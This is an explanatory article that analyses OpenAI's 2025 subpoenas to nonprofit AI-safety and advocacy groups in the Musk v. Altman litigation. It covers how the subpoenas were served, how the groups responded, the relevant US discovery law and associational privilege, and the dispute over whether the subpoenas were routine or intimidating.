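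### How the other demands differed

Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas, one for himself and one for the Midas Project, which he described as identical. Kwon published Johnston's as well, and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53. It asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources and all documents on OpenAI's governance and structure. It also asked about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. The list sent to Calvin mentions that subject only in connection with bids to buy OpenAI or its assets.

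The governance request was the most sensitive one for the Midas Project. Field reports that the material behind the OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. The group also held private information about the people who signed the transparency letter.

Johnston said that OpenAI had "practically speaking" asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview, which Landymore reported in Futurism, he dropped the qualification and said that OpenAI was "asking for every former employee we had spoken to". Like Calvin, he was describing the effect of a broad request, as his earlier wording made clearer.

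According to Field, OpenAI demanded all of LASST's documents and communications about two other California bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, failed in 2025.

Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so OpenAI had some reason to ask whether he had worked with LASST on it. That doesn't explain why it needed every document on the subject. The veto came three months before OpenAI published its restructuring plan, so many of LASST's documents on the bill would have predated the campaign against the plan. AB 501 was much more closely connected to the restructuring, although not necessarily to Musk.

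The San Francisco Foundation's subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that it also called for all the foundation's information on "anything connected to OpenAI's structure, governance, et cetera". Read literally, that request would include any correspondence with Bonta's office about the foundation's petition.

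Ekō had a different difficulty with a request for all communications regarding Musk, which Belanger (2025) describes in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Some recipients publicly criticised Musk's companies even more than they criticised OpenAI. If such a group took the request literally, it would have to search the records of its own campaigns against the man OpenAI suspected of funding it. Page says Ekō also received the general demands about its funders and OpenAI's governance.

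Less is known about the other subpoenas. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said the subpoenas to the institute and Tegmark were "quite broad", like those sent to Encode and others. The demands made of CANI have not become public in similar detail.

### Delivery at home

A subpoena takes effect only once delivered, and lawyers in American cases usually hire a process server to deliver it. Calvin and Johnston both described a knock at the door, though in different circumstances.

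Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with the papers. He told Field that he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, dates the visit to early August and says that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Calvin, the first addressed to Encode and the second to him. Calvin wrote instead that OpenAI sent Encode's subpoena to the group's corporate address.

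Calvin remembered that the deputy came on a Tuesday. His subpoena mentions the transparency letter, which came out on Monday 4 August, so the visit was probably on 5 or 12 August.

Kwon disputed that the visit could have been a surprise. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its normal vendor, that sheriff's deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

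The explanation about the deputy is plausible. According to Al-Sibai, the delivery took place in Washington, DC, which has no sheriff of its own, so the deputy was probably from somewhere else and doing private work. Calvin never claimed that the deputy was there on police business, although someone who finds a uniformed officer at the door may not appreciate the distinction. (No account says what the deputy was wearing.)

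Kwon's claim about a call also has support. A month before he made it, the San Francisco Standard reported that Calvin had received strange calls for several days before the deputy came. But the word "strange" suggests that Calvin did not understand what the callers wanted, and neither account mentions an agreed appointment. Kwon was also repeating what others had told him. Most likely, the vendor did call, but Calvin did not know when to expect a delivery, or perhaps even that one was coming.

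Johnston was travelling in California on the evening of 19 August when his roommate texted him that a man had come to his home in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI had hired the process server through a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received both subpoenas by email. Landymore's description of OpenAI suddenly turning up on Johnston's doorstep is misleading, since Johnston met neither the company's staff nor the man it had hired.

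### What the groups answered

Encode, whose lawyers worked for free, refused to hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had sent OpenAI a formal response explaining that Musk did not fund the group. He also wrote on X that he had objected to providing his private communications because OpenAI had no legal right to them.

Kwon gave a compatible account, saying that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests. This makes sense if Calvin had no documents about Musk but had some about SB 53 and was unwilling to share them.

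They disagreed more about what happened next. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon described "civil and professional" exchanges between the lawyers. Both could be right if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent its formal refusal, but neither man published the correspondence.

OpenAI does not appear to have asked a court to enforce the subpoena to Encode. Calvin said he had heard nothing more. On 10 October, only eight days after the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena, Kwon wrote that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that" and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

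Johnston also hired a lawyer, who advised him that he did not have to produce everything. Field wrote that Johnston had been able "for now" to avoid providing everything OpenAI wanted, so he may have provided some of it. Johnston had no objection to saying whether Musk funded the Midas Project. He said Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it", since the group's tax filing already showed that it had raised less than $75,000 in the previous year.

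Two of the groups had answered the question about their funding before OpenAI subpoenaed them. Bell said the San Francisco Foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before its subpoena to ask about the restructuring, and had told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. According to Belanger, Ekō had also given OpenAI information about its funding. OpenAI did not have to accept these answers without proof, but it could have begun by asking for documents that would confirm them.

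It is unclear what these two groups produced afterwards, or how LASST, CANI and the Future of Life Institute responded. There is no public sign that OpenAI found evidence in any of the groups' files that Musk was funding or directing them.

### How the subpoenas became public

Emily Shugerman of The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September 2025. She described Calvin's subpoena as a request for documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and about communications with Musk and Zuckerberg. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* lists CANI among the groups that had faced subpoenas or complaints from OpenAI by then. The Standard also reported that an OpenAI representative had told critics on a call that competitors were funding them and had asked the funders to "reveal themselves".

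thezvi took from this early coverage that OpenAI was looking only for links to Musk and Zuckerberg. The demand for Calvin's communications about SB 53 became widely known on 10 October, when Calvin posted his own account on X. He told Goldman that he had held back while the bill was under negotiation because he did not want the story to be about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Calvin was also reacting to a post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill.

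Johnston responded with his own story the same day. Kwon then published the requests to Calvin so that people could "judge for themselves", and later released Johnston's subpoena too. This settled most of the argument about what OpenAI had asked for, because readers no longer had to rely on the recipients' descriptions, but it did little to help OpenAI. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as no friend of AI safety advocates, replied that the text contradicted Kwon because it covered all communications about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance.

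On 15 October, NBC News published interviews in which nonprofits accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to silence its critics. Five days later, Field named all seven groups in The Verge and gave the subpoena dates for Johnston, Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did not comment to The Verge before publication. Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" because the press was now writing about them instead of the restructuring.

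## What the law allows in such subpoenas and how the court responded

Under Rule 45 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, OpenAI's lawyers could issue these subpoenas just by signing them. A judge normally sees a subpoena only if the recipient or the sender asks for a ruling.

### From subpoena to court order

A recipient can object in writing to handing over documents. Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* gives the deadline as 14 days after delivery or the compliance date, whichever comes first. The usual grounds are privilege, relevance and the burden of complying. After objecting, the recipient doesn't have to produce anything unless a court orders it to.

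If the recipient of a subpoena objects, the sender can negotiate or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order the recipient to comply. The recipient can also go to court first with a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel all or part of the subpoena. Ignoring a subpoena is much riskier than objecting, because a court can punish the recipient for contempt.

OpenAI's dispute with Meta followed these steps. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*, OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked for a court order in August. With Encode, the process seems to have stopped after Encode objected. If OpenAI never replied, as Nathan Calvin says, Encode had no legal duty to do anything more.

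Calvin also wrote that OpenAI had "no legal right to ask" for his private communications. That is too strong, because a party can ask for more than a court would make the recipient produce. But under Rule 45, lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden on the recipient, and a court can make them pay lost earnings and legal fees if they don't.

A judge who orders an outsider to comply with a subpoena must also protect it from significant expense. According to material published by the federal judiciary, many courts include the labour of finding and reviewing documents in that expense, and this may cover some lawyers' fees. Technically, though, the protection starts only after the recipient has objected and the sender has filed a motion, so a small group may have to pay a lawyer well before a judge considers who should bear the cost.

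### Relevance and burden

Under Rule 26's general limits on discovery, the information sought must be relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit and not protected by privilege. Relevance is easy to show, since a document doesn't have to prove anything by itself.

Since 2015 the rule has also explicitly required discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers how much the information would help resolve the dispute, how much money is at stake, who has better access to the information, what resources the parties have, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Musk and OpenAI were fighting over billions of dollars, which justifies extensive searches of each other's files but is a weaker reason to search those of a three-person nonprofit that was not suing anyone.

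Judges have a separate duty under Rule 45 to protect nonparties from undue burden. Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018) found that courts apply the rule's protections inconsistently, so a nonprofit's lawyer could not have promised that a judge would rule in its favor.

### Associational privilege

Advocacy groups can also invoke associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors and internal communications. The privilege comes from a 1950s dispute in which Alabama demanded the records of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The NAACP produced almost everything except its membership lists, and an Alabama court held it in contempt and fined it $100,000, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

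The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The Court found that members risked reprisals if their names became known, and that Alabama had shown no "controlling justification" for discouraging people from joining. The test is therefore whether disclosure would deter people from associating and, if so, whether the need for the information justifies that.

The later case *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to OpenAI's subpoenas because it concerned discovery about a political campaign. Two same-sex couples had challenged Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, and demanded the internal strategy communications of the campaign behind it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with the campaign and set out a two-step test.

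The group must first show that disclosure could discourage people from taking part or speaking freely, which is not very difficult. A member of the campaign's executive committee declared that he would communicate differently in future and might not sponsor another measure. The judges thought the campaign's evidence lacked detail but accepted it.

The side seeking the documents must then show that they are "highly relevant", a stricter standard than Rule 26's. It must also have tailored its request carefully, and the information must be unavailable from other sources. The judge weighs this need against the harm to the group. The couples' request met the ordinary relevance standard but not the stricter one, partly because they could study the messages voters had received.

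The Ninth Circuit noted that the privilege applies even when all parties to the lawsuit are private, so it could protect a nonprofit from a company as well as a government. The judges added that an order keeping the documents confidential would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. However, they protected only private discussions of strategy and messages within a campaign's core group. The privilege did not cover appeals to voters or attempts to recruit supporters.

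A later ruling in the same case is more helpful to OpenAI. Proposition 8's supporters sought documents from groups that had campaigned against it and were not parties to the lawsuit. According to eDiscovery Law's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger, 2010 WL 1135781 (N.D. Cal. Mar. 22, 2010)* (2010), the trial judge upheld an order to produce documents despite a "minimal" showing of relevance. A magistrate judge had already reduced the work by requiring the groups to review only documents that matched a few search terms and letting one group search its central server instead of 75 hard drives.

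The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, agreed to turn over documents to avoid delaying the case, but maintained that private communications among coalition partners were protected. A group working on a public campaign therefore can't assume that all its files are protected, even if it has stayed out of the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general's office the names of their major donors. OpenAI's critics later petitioned the defendant, Attorney General Rob Bonta. As Howe (2021) explains, Chief Justice Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. The government must also tailor its demand narrowly, though it need not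 choose the least restrictive method.

Only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Reason reports that Justice Thomas wanted a stricter test, while Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have left the question open. The Court still struck down California's rule because it affected practically every charity that raised money in the state, and the state could not show that the names it collected had ever led it to begin an investigation.

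Both sides of the OpenAI dispute could cite this ruling. According to Jones Day (2021), the Court mentioned subpoenas as a less burdensome alternative to collecting everyone's donor information in advance. But a subpoena's advantage is that it can target a particular suspicion, whereas OpenAI asked Encode and the Midas Project to identify all their funders.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Found. v. Bonta* also makes it harder to rely on a promise of secrecy. An appeals court had let California collect donors' names if it did not publish them, and the justices still rejected the requirement. But they were judging a regulator's general rule, so a court would have to apply their reasoning to a private lawsuit by analogy, whereas *Perry* applies more directly.

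### Two requests compared

OpenAI's nine requests to Calvin included one for documents about donations from Musk and another for all documents about SB 53, the California AI safety bill, and the law treats these two requests very differently.

| Test | Donations from Musk | All documents on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the lawsuit | Plausible, as evidence that Musk was paying OpenAI's critics | Little, except for documents about Musk's involvement |
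| Burden on the recipient | Small: a search for one man and his companies | Large: the complete files of a long lobbying effort |
| Other sources | Musk's own records | Few for private strategy, but no clear need for it |
| Harm to association | Exposes at most one donor and his intermediaries | Exposes plans, allies and confidential contacts |
| Prospects in court | Reasonable, perhaps after some narrowing | Very poor without a rewrite |

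The donations request is weakest on whether OpenAI could get the information elsewhere. Musk was a party to the case, so OpenAI could demand his records without involving Encode. Meta raised the same objection to the subpoena it received. In TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers complain that Musk's side explained a lack of documents about the bid by saying it was mostly discussed orally.

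That explanation is weaker for donations, which leave financial records. But OpenAI also asked about money that Musk gave "indirectly", and a recipient might know about an intermediary Musk had failed to disclose. Checking both ends of a suspected payment is reasonable if there is some basis for the suspicion. Even thezvi, who was scathing about the subpoena as a whole, called this request "relatively well-scoped" and did not blame OpenAI for making it.

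The privilege could still apply because OpenAI was asking about a donor. But the risk of deterring donors is small when the question is only about Musk, who was already suing the company and publicly attacking it.

The SB 53 request conflicts directly with *Perry*. Encode's drafts and discussions with allies were private communications about political strategy, and OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit cited a ruling on the risk that a litigant could use an association's lobbying strategy to gain "an unfair advantage" in politics. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that some of Encode's messages about the bill might involve former OpenAI employees.

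*Perry* might not protect everything in Encode's files. A message meant to persuade a legislator, for example, is not an internal discussion of strategy. OpenAI would still have had to explain what that message had to do with Musk. It could have avoided most of the problem by asking only for documents about Musk's involvement in Encode's work on the bill.

### What the counterclaims add

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises to him. Whether he later gave money to Encode has almost nothing to do with that. OpenAI's best reason for asking about such funding was its counterclaims about Musk's alleged harassment.

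TRT World lists conduct from the ruling that let those counterclaims proceed, and paying nonprofits is not on the list. OpenAI would have had to argue that secret payments were part of the same campaign or were evidence of Musk's aims. OpenAI's webpage about Musk refers to a smear campaign by him "and his intermediaries". If he worked through others, their records could be relevant.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that it was "really hard" to see how the question of Musk's funding was relevant, especially since the suspected links were so speculative. This may be too strict a reading of Rule 26, because proof that Musk was secretly paying several of OpenAI's critics would have helped OpenAI's case considerably. His point is stronger under *Perry*, because the "highly relevant" standard would be hard to meet with a suspicion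 backed by little evidence.

OpenAI also lost another possible reason to investigate Musk's behaviour, at least for a time. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that the judge struck out several of its defences, including the argument that Musk's "unclean hands" barred his claims. Those defences could still return, since the same order struck out the argument that Musk had sued too late, and that argument later won OpenAI the trial.

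### Hedley's objections and OpenAI's reply

Page Hedley, a former litigator who posts on X as Michael Page, wrote the most detailed public criticism of the subpoenas. He was responding to OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had written that an outsider who joins a lawsuit becomes "subject to standard legal processes".

thezvi reproduces Hedley's reply. Filing an amicus brief had not made Encode a party to the case. Nonprofits often file such briefs, Hedley wrote, and it is "HIGHLY unusual" for anyone to subpoena them over it. He pointed out that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the case too, and joked that he expected her subpoena was on its way.

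This is a good answer to Kwon, but it doesn't show that the subpoena was improper. Rule 45 lets parties get evidence from people outside a case. Filing a brief did not make Encode's files more relevant, but they could have been subpoenaed even if Encode had stayed out of the case.

Hedley also argued that OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's effort by reading the brief. That is only partly true, because the brief's disclosure would not have revealed an unrestricted grant from Musk.

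Hedley's objection to the scope of the requests was stronger. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to information about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were "narrowly tailored and well-founded", but he thought they were neither. OpenAI had asked about state bills, its own governance and all the groups' funders. Its only apparent reason to suspect a connection to Musk was that the groups opposed the restructuring, but the four whose subpoenas Hedley discussed had all publicly criticised Musk.

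Kwon answered critics of the SB 53 request by saying that lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, which fairly describes much American discovery. In the sequel to *Perry*, a court narrowed a demand to something manageable. OpenAI may not have expected to receive everything it listed.

Narrowing a request costs the recipient money. Grimmelmann said that the nonprofits would face expensive searches if they complied and large legal bills if they fought. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which is trivial in a dispute between Musk and OpenAI but significant for an organisation with three employees.

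Kwon's defence is also weaker where associational privilege applies, because under *Perry* the sender must tailor the request carefully. The judges blocked the couples' request instead of rewriting it, and left open whether a more careful one might succeed.

Kwon also said that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way". This works for the questions about Musk, but not for those about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance, because Encode obviously had documents on those subjects.

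### The August 2025 order

Critics often cite an order from late August 2025 as evidence that a judge had condemned OpenAI's tactics. Thomas Hixson issued the order as the magistrate judge in Musk v. Altman, where he handled discovery disputes for the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

The immediate dispute was about Musk's bid and Meta's possible part in it, although neither Meta nor Mark Zuckerberg had signed the letter of intent, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI wanted Meta's documents and wanted to question Musk, other bidders and a representative of xAI under oath in depositions. Musk's lawyers replied that he and xAI had already produced documents about the bid, and that this "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI said its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years".

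Hixson sided with Musk and blocked further discovery into the offer and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg, finding that it "must wait" (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). He had previously let OpenAI investigate Musk's efforts to acquire the company and his past plans for it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that he was reconsidering that decision after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

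The judge clearly criticized how far OpenAI was going, but neither account describes a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Calvin was careful about this, writing that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. In his response to Kwon, thezvi went further, citing the judge's admonishment as if it applied to OpenAI's questions about Encode's funding. The phrase "potential discovery" could cover subpoenas to outsiders, but the reported decision concerned the bid and Meta.

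The order still weakened parts of the subpoenas by implication. OpenAI had asked Calvin for all documents about the bid and for his communications with Meta and Zuckerberg about OpenAI. The order postponed questions about the bid even for Meta, whose chief executive Musk had approached, so there was little reason for a nonprofit with no known role in the bid to answer them first.

The order also made the counterclaims a less convincing justification for demanding documents at that point, because Hixson had postponed discovery about the bid, one of OpenAI's most concrete allegations against Musk. OpenAI could have replied that donations to nonprofits were a separate subject that Hixson had not addressed. It continued to use subpoenas after the order, and the Future of Life Institute received one on 2 October.

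On 30 April 2026, Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the way for evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial to question the lawyers.

No court appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. A court would have ruled only if OpenAI had asked it to enforce a subpoena or a recipient had asked it to quash one, and there is no public report of either. Hixson might not have made the ruling anyway, because a motion to compel normally goes to the federal court where the recipient must comply. For Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, that could have been in Oklahoma. The appeals court covering that state recognised associational privilege between private litigants in 1987, in a case that *Perry* cites, so he would probably have had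 much the same defence there as in California.

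## Whether the subpoenas were routine or intimidation

No court ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics, so the two sides argued about them in public, mostly in October 2025. Nathan Calvin of Encode accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called its subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation".

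### OpenAI's justification

OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was attacking it in several ways at once. By August 2025 he had sued it twice, organised a bid for the charity's assets that the company considered a sham, and approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the bid. OpenAI (2025) asked the court in its counterclaims to bar him from "further unlawful and unfair action". Such an order would achieve little if he could continue through other people, so it made sense to find out whether he was paying any of them.

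thezvi quotes Kwon's explanation at length. Encode had been one of the first outsiders to support Musk in court, Kwon wrote, and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange that an AI safety group would side with Musk at all. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He added that a subpoena carries no penalty and assigns no fault, and that OpenAI had been asking for some time who paid for Encode's work on the lawsuit and on SB 53, the California AI safety bill.

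This did not explain the subpoenas to groups that had stayed out of the lawsuit. Kwon later wrote that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and former chief of staff to California's governor, said more bluntly that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when anyone asks who funds them, according to The Decoder. Their funding was a fair subject to raise, because companies sometimes pay for apparently independent advocacy and a lot of money was entering AI politics. Tech investors and AI firms had by then put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of AI regulation, though that money was on the industry's side.

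Kwon's argument is weakest where it treats opposition to the restructuring as a sign of helping Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most of the AI safety community was sceptical of the change. If so, Encode's brief needs no special explanation, because a group that wants a charity to control AGI will support a lawsuit to keep the charity in control, regardless of who files it.

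O'Leary's concern about funders with stakes in competitors also went beyond the counterclaims. Someone could own Anthropic shares and fund an AI safety group without ever dealing with Musk. That conflict of interest would be worth disclosing, but it wouldn't help OpenAI prove that Musk had harassed it.

Kwon denied that the subpoenas had anything to do with SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. As evidence of good faith, he said OpenAI had been among the first to sign the European Union's AI code of practice and had let government institutes in the US and Britain test its models. But OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom's office had asked California to accept much the same commitments as compliance with the state's own rules. Whether or not that counts as opposition, the company had an interest in what the final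 law said.

### The evidence of a connection to Musk or Meta

Encode denied any link to Musk, which answered most of what OpenAI could reasonably ask, and Calvin added that Musk was not behind SB 53. According to Goldman, the group also denied any funding from Musk in its formal response to the subpoena, where a lie would have been much riskier than on X. These denials answer the question that mattered to the lawsuit, but they don't identify who funds Encode, which was part of Kwon's complaint.

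Kwon's description of the Midas Project as suddenly newly formed was misleading. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports founder Tyler Johnston's reply that the group was 19 months old. That dates it to about March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit but nine months before OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Johnston said the group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. It had also said that Musk ran xAI badly enough to make OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

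The group's income of less than $75,000 is weaker evidence than Johnston suggested. It rules out a large donation in that year, but one person could have supplied most of such a small budget, and the figure does not cover 2025, when the group published the OpenAI Files. The statement in the Files denying any funding from Musk or OpenAI's other competitors is a better reason to doubt the connection. OpenAI could have read that statement two months before subpoenaing Johnston.

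Months before OpenAI subpoenaed it, the San Francisco Foundation had assured the company in person that it had no relationship with Musk. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, says OpenAI's representatives did not answer the foundation's own questions at that meeting, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The foundation has more than $1 billion in assets, so it had little need for Musk's money. Its petition did use his bid to set a minimum value for OpenAI's charitable assets, but the bid was the only public offer, and anyone trying to value the assets would have looked at it.

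Ekō is an even less likely ally for Musk. Its director, Emma Ruby-Sachs, told NBC News that the group had told OpenAI before the subpoena that over 70% of its funding came from small online donations. Ekō had also run several campaigns against Musk in the past year. One called for his removal as head of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, and included a Times Square billboard showing him in a crown. OpenAI would need strong evidence to make it believable that Musk had paid a group that was publicly attacking him, and it offered none.

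Less is publicly known about the finances of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Its founder's work as Encode's lawyer connects it to the lawsuit but not to Musk, whom it had publicly criticised, according to Page Hedley.

Musk donated to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so OpenAI had a factual basis for asking about him. But the donation is poor evidence of a plot against OpenAI, because Musk helped found the company that same year. He also signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but OpenAI already knew about that. OpenAI could have asked the institute whether Musk had given or promised it money since suing the company, and few people would have objected.

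The suspicion about Meta comes from Musk's approach to Zuckerberg. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* describes text messages in which Musk asked whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP", and Zuckerberg suggested a phone call. OpenAI itself said in an August 2025 court filing that Zuckerberg did not join the bid, according to The American Bazaar. No public evidence connects Meta's money to any of the nonprofits.

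### CANI's backers

OpenAI had better grounds to suspect the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). In February 2025 CANI sponsored a California bill, AB 501, that could have stopped the restructuring. The coalition was so new that it had not yet filed tax documents showing its income. Its president was Jeffrey Gardner, the law school exam tutor whom OpenAI later called a "prop".

O'Leary wrote to CANI that spring to request a meeting and the names of its funders. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal aimed at its for-profit* (2025), she said that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's campaign. OpenAI's lawyers would soon make the same argument from resemblance about the charities' petition, but in CANI's case there was also a real gap in the public record.

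CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, told Politico that Musk did not fund the coalition, which she described as a grassroots organisation. The two funders she named were Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who also represented the twelve former OpenAI employees in court, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. The family had appealed to Musk to look into Balaji's death, but that isn't evidence that he gave CANI money.

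Politico found no definite sign of a link to Musk apart from OpenAI's suggestions. But Warren said only that the funders "included" Lessig and the family, so there may have been others. CANI could have weakened OpenAI's case considerably by publishing its full list of funders.

OpenAI's best-known clue that CANI was connected to Musk was that a company called Tesla Place, LLC owned Gardner's home. This was very weak evidence, since anyone trying to hide a connection to Musk would presumably have chosen another name. Gizmodo attributes the innocent explanation of the name to Gardner, while The Decoder attributes it to the elderly couple who own the house and quotes them as saying "Elon doesn't know anything about it".

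In July 2025, after trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI also filed a complaint against the coalition with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying laws. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) quotes O'Leary's allegation of "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act". A regulator was a sensible place to take the allegation, because the commission can investigate who paid for lobbying even if the answer is irrelevant to a private lawsuit.

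By then the bill's author, Diane Papan, had rewritten it so that it no longer threatened the restructuring, and OpenAI didn't need the complaint to defeat the original proposal. The company may have sincerely wanted to expose Musk, or it may have wanted to discourage other groups from sponsoring similar bills.

### What emerged in 2026

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk v. Altman, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). In the letter, he also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI, according to Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called it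 a coordinated effort by "two of the wealthiest, most powerful people in the world". The California attorney general's office said only that it was reviewing the letter.

Kwon relied partly on a New Yorker article about Sam Altman published that day. It reported that intermediaries "directly connected to, and in at least one case compensated by, Musk" had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. This is the best available support for OpenAI's broader theory, because it indicates that people close to Musk were working against the company out of public view. It also makes OpenAI look less paranoid for asking in 2025 whether he was using intermediaries.

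It does not follow that Musk was using these nonprofits. The intermediaries were circulating material on Altman's private life and finances, while the subpoenaed groups mostly wrote about corporate governance and AI regulation. News accounts of Kwon's letter do not mention any of the seven groups. The letter asked California's attorney general to investigate Musk, so it would have been an obvious place to say that he was secretly paying California charities to lobby that office, if OpenAI had found this. The apparent omission is evidence against the theory, but it is not decisive, because several of the groups had refused to hand over documents.

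Kwon also had a more immediate reason to write to the attorneys general. He told them that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion in damages from the OpenAI Foundation, enough to cripple it. That gave them a reason to care about the trial whether or not Musk had hidden allies.

The trial did not settle who was funding OpenAI's critics. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no decisive document on any part of the case, which had become a question of whether to believe Musk or Altman.

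One exchange was slightly awkward for OpenAI's theory. Robertson (2026) writes that the company's lawyer, Savitt, pointed out to Musk that he had not started any nonprofits since OpenAI, despite having the money. Musk answered that he thought he had started one with OpenAI, "but they stole the charity". To cast doubt on Musk's commitment to charity, OpenAI was now presenting him as a man with little interest in nonprofits, though he could still have given money to other people's.

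### The choice of recipients and the timing

The critics' main argument is that the subpoenaed groups had little in common except their opposition to the restructuring. Only Encode had filed a brief, so Kwon's original justification did not apply to the other groups. His later justification applied to all of them, but it would also have applied to almost anyone else who campaigned against the plan.

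OpenAI did not subpoena every group that campaigned against it. As of October 2025, neither Public Citizen nor the Tech Oversight Project had reported receiving a subpoena, although both had publicly attacked the company. Leaving them out would be odd if OpenAI simply wanted to frighten its loudest critics. If it was following Musk's money, one would expect it to concentrate on groups with a known tie to him, but only the Future of Life Institute had one, so neither explanation fits its choices very well.

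Critics also pointed out that the subpoenas arrived while officials were making decisions important to OpenAI. The table lists the events in the lawsuit alongside those decisions.

| Date in 2025 | In the lawsuit | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | OpenAI files its counterclaims | California charities petition their attorney general |
| July | OpenAI has by now tried to subpoena CANI | OpenAI files its lobbying complaint against CANI |
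| Early August | Calvin receives his subpoena | Critics publish the transparency letter; SB 53 is under negotiation |
| 12 August | The judge lets the counterclaims proceed | |
| 19 August | OpenAI serves the Midas Project | |
| End of September | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 2 October | The Future of Life Institute receives its subpoena | |
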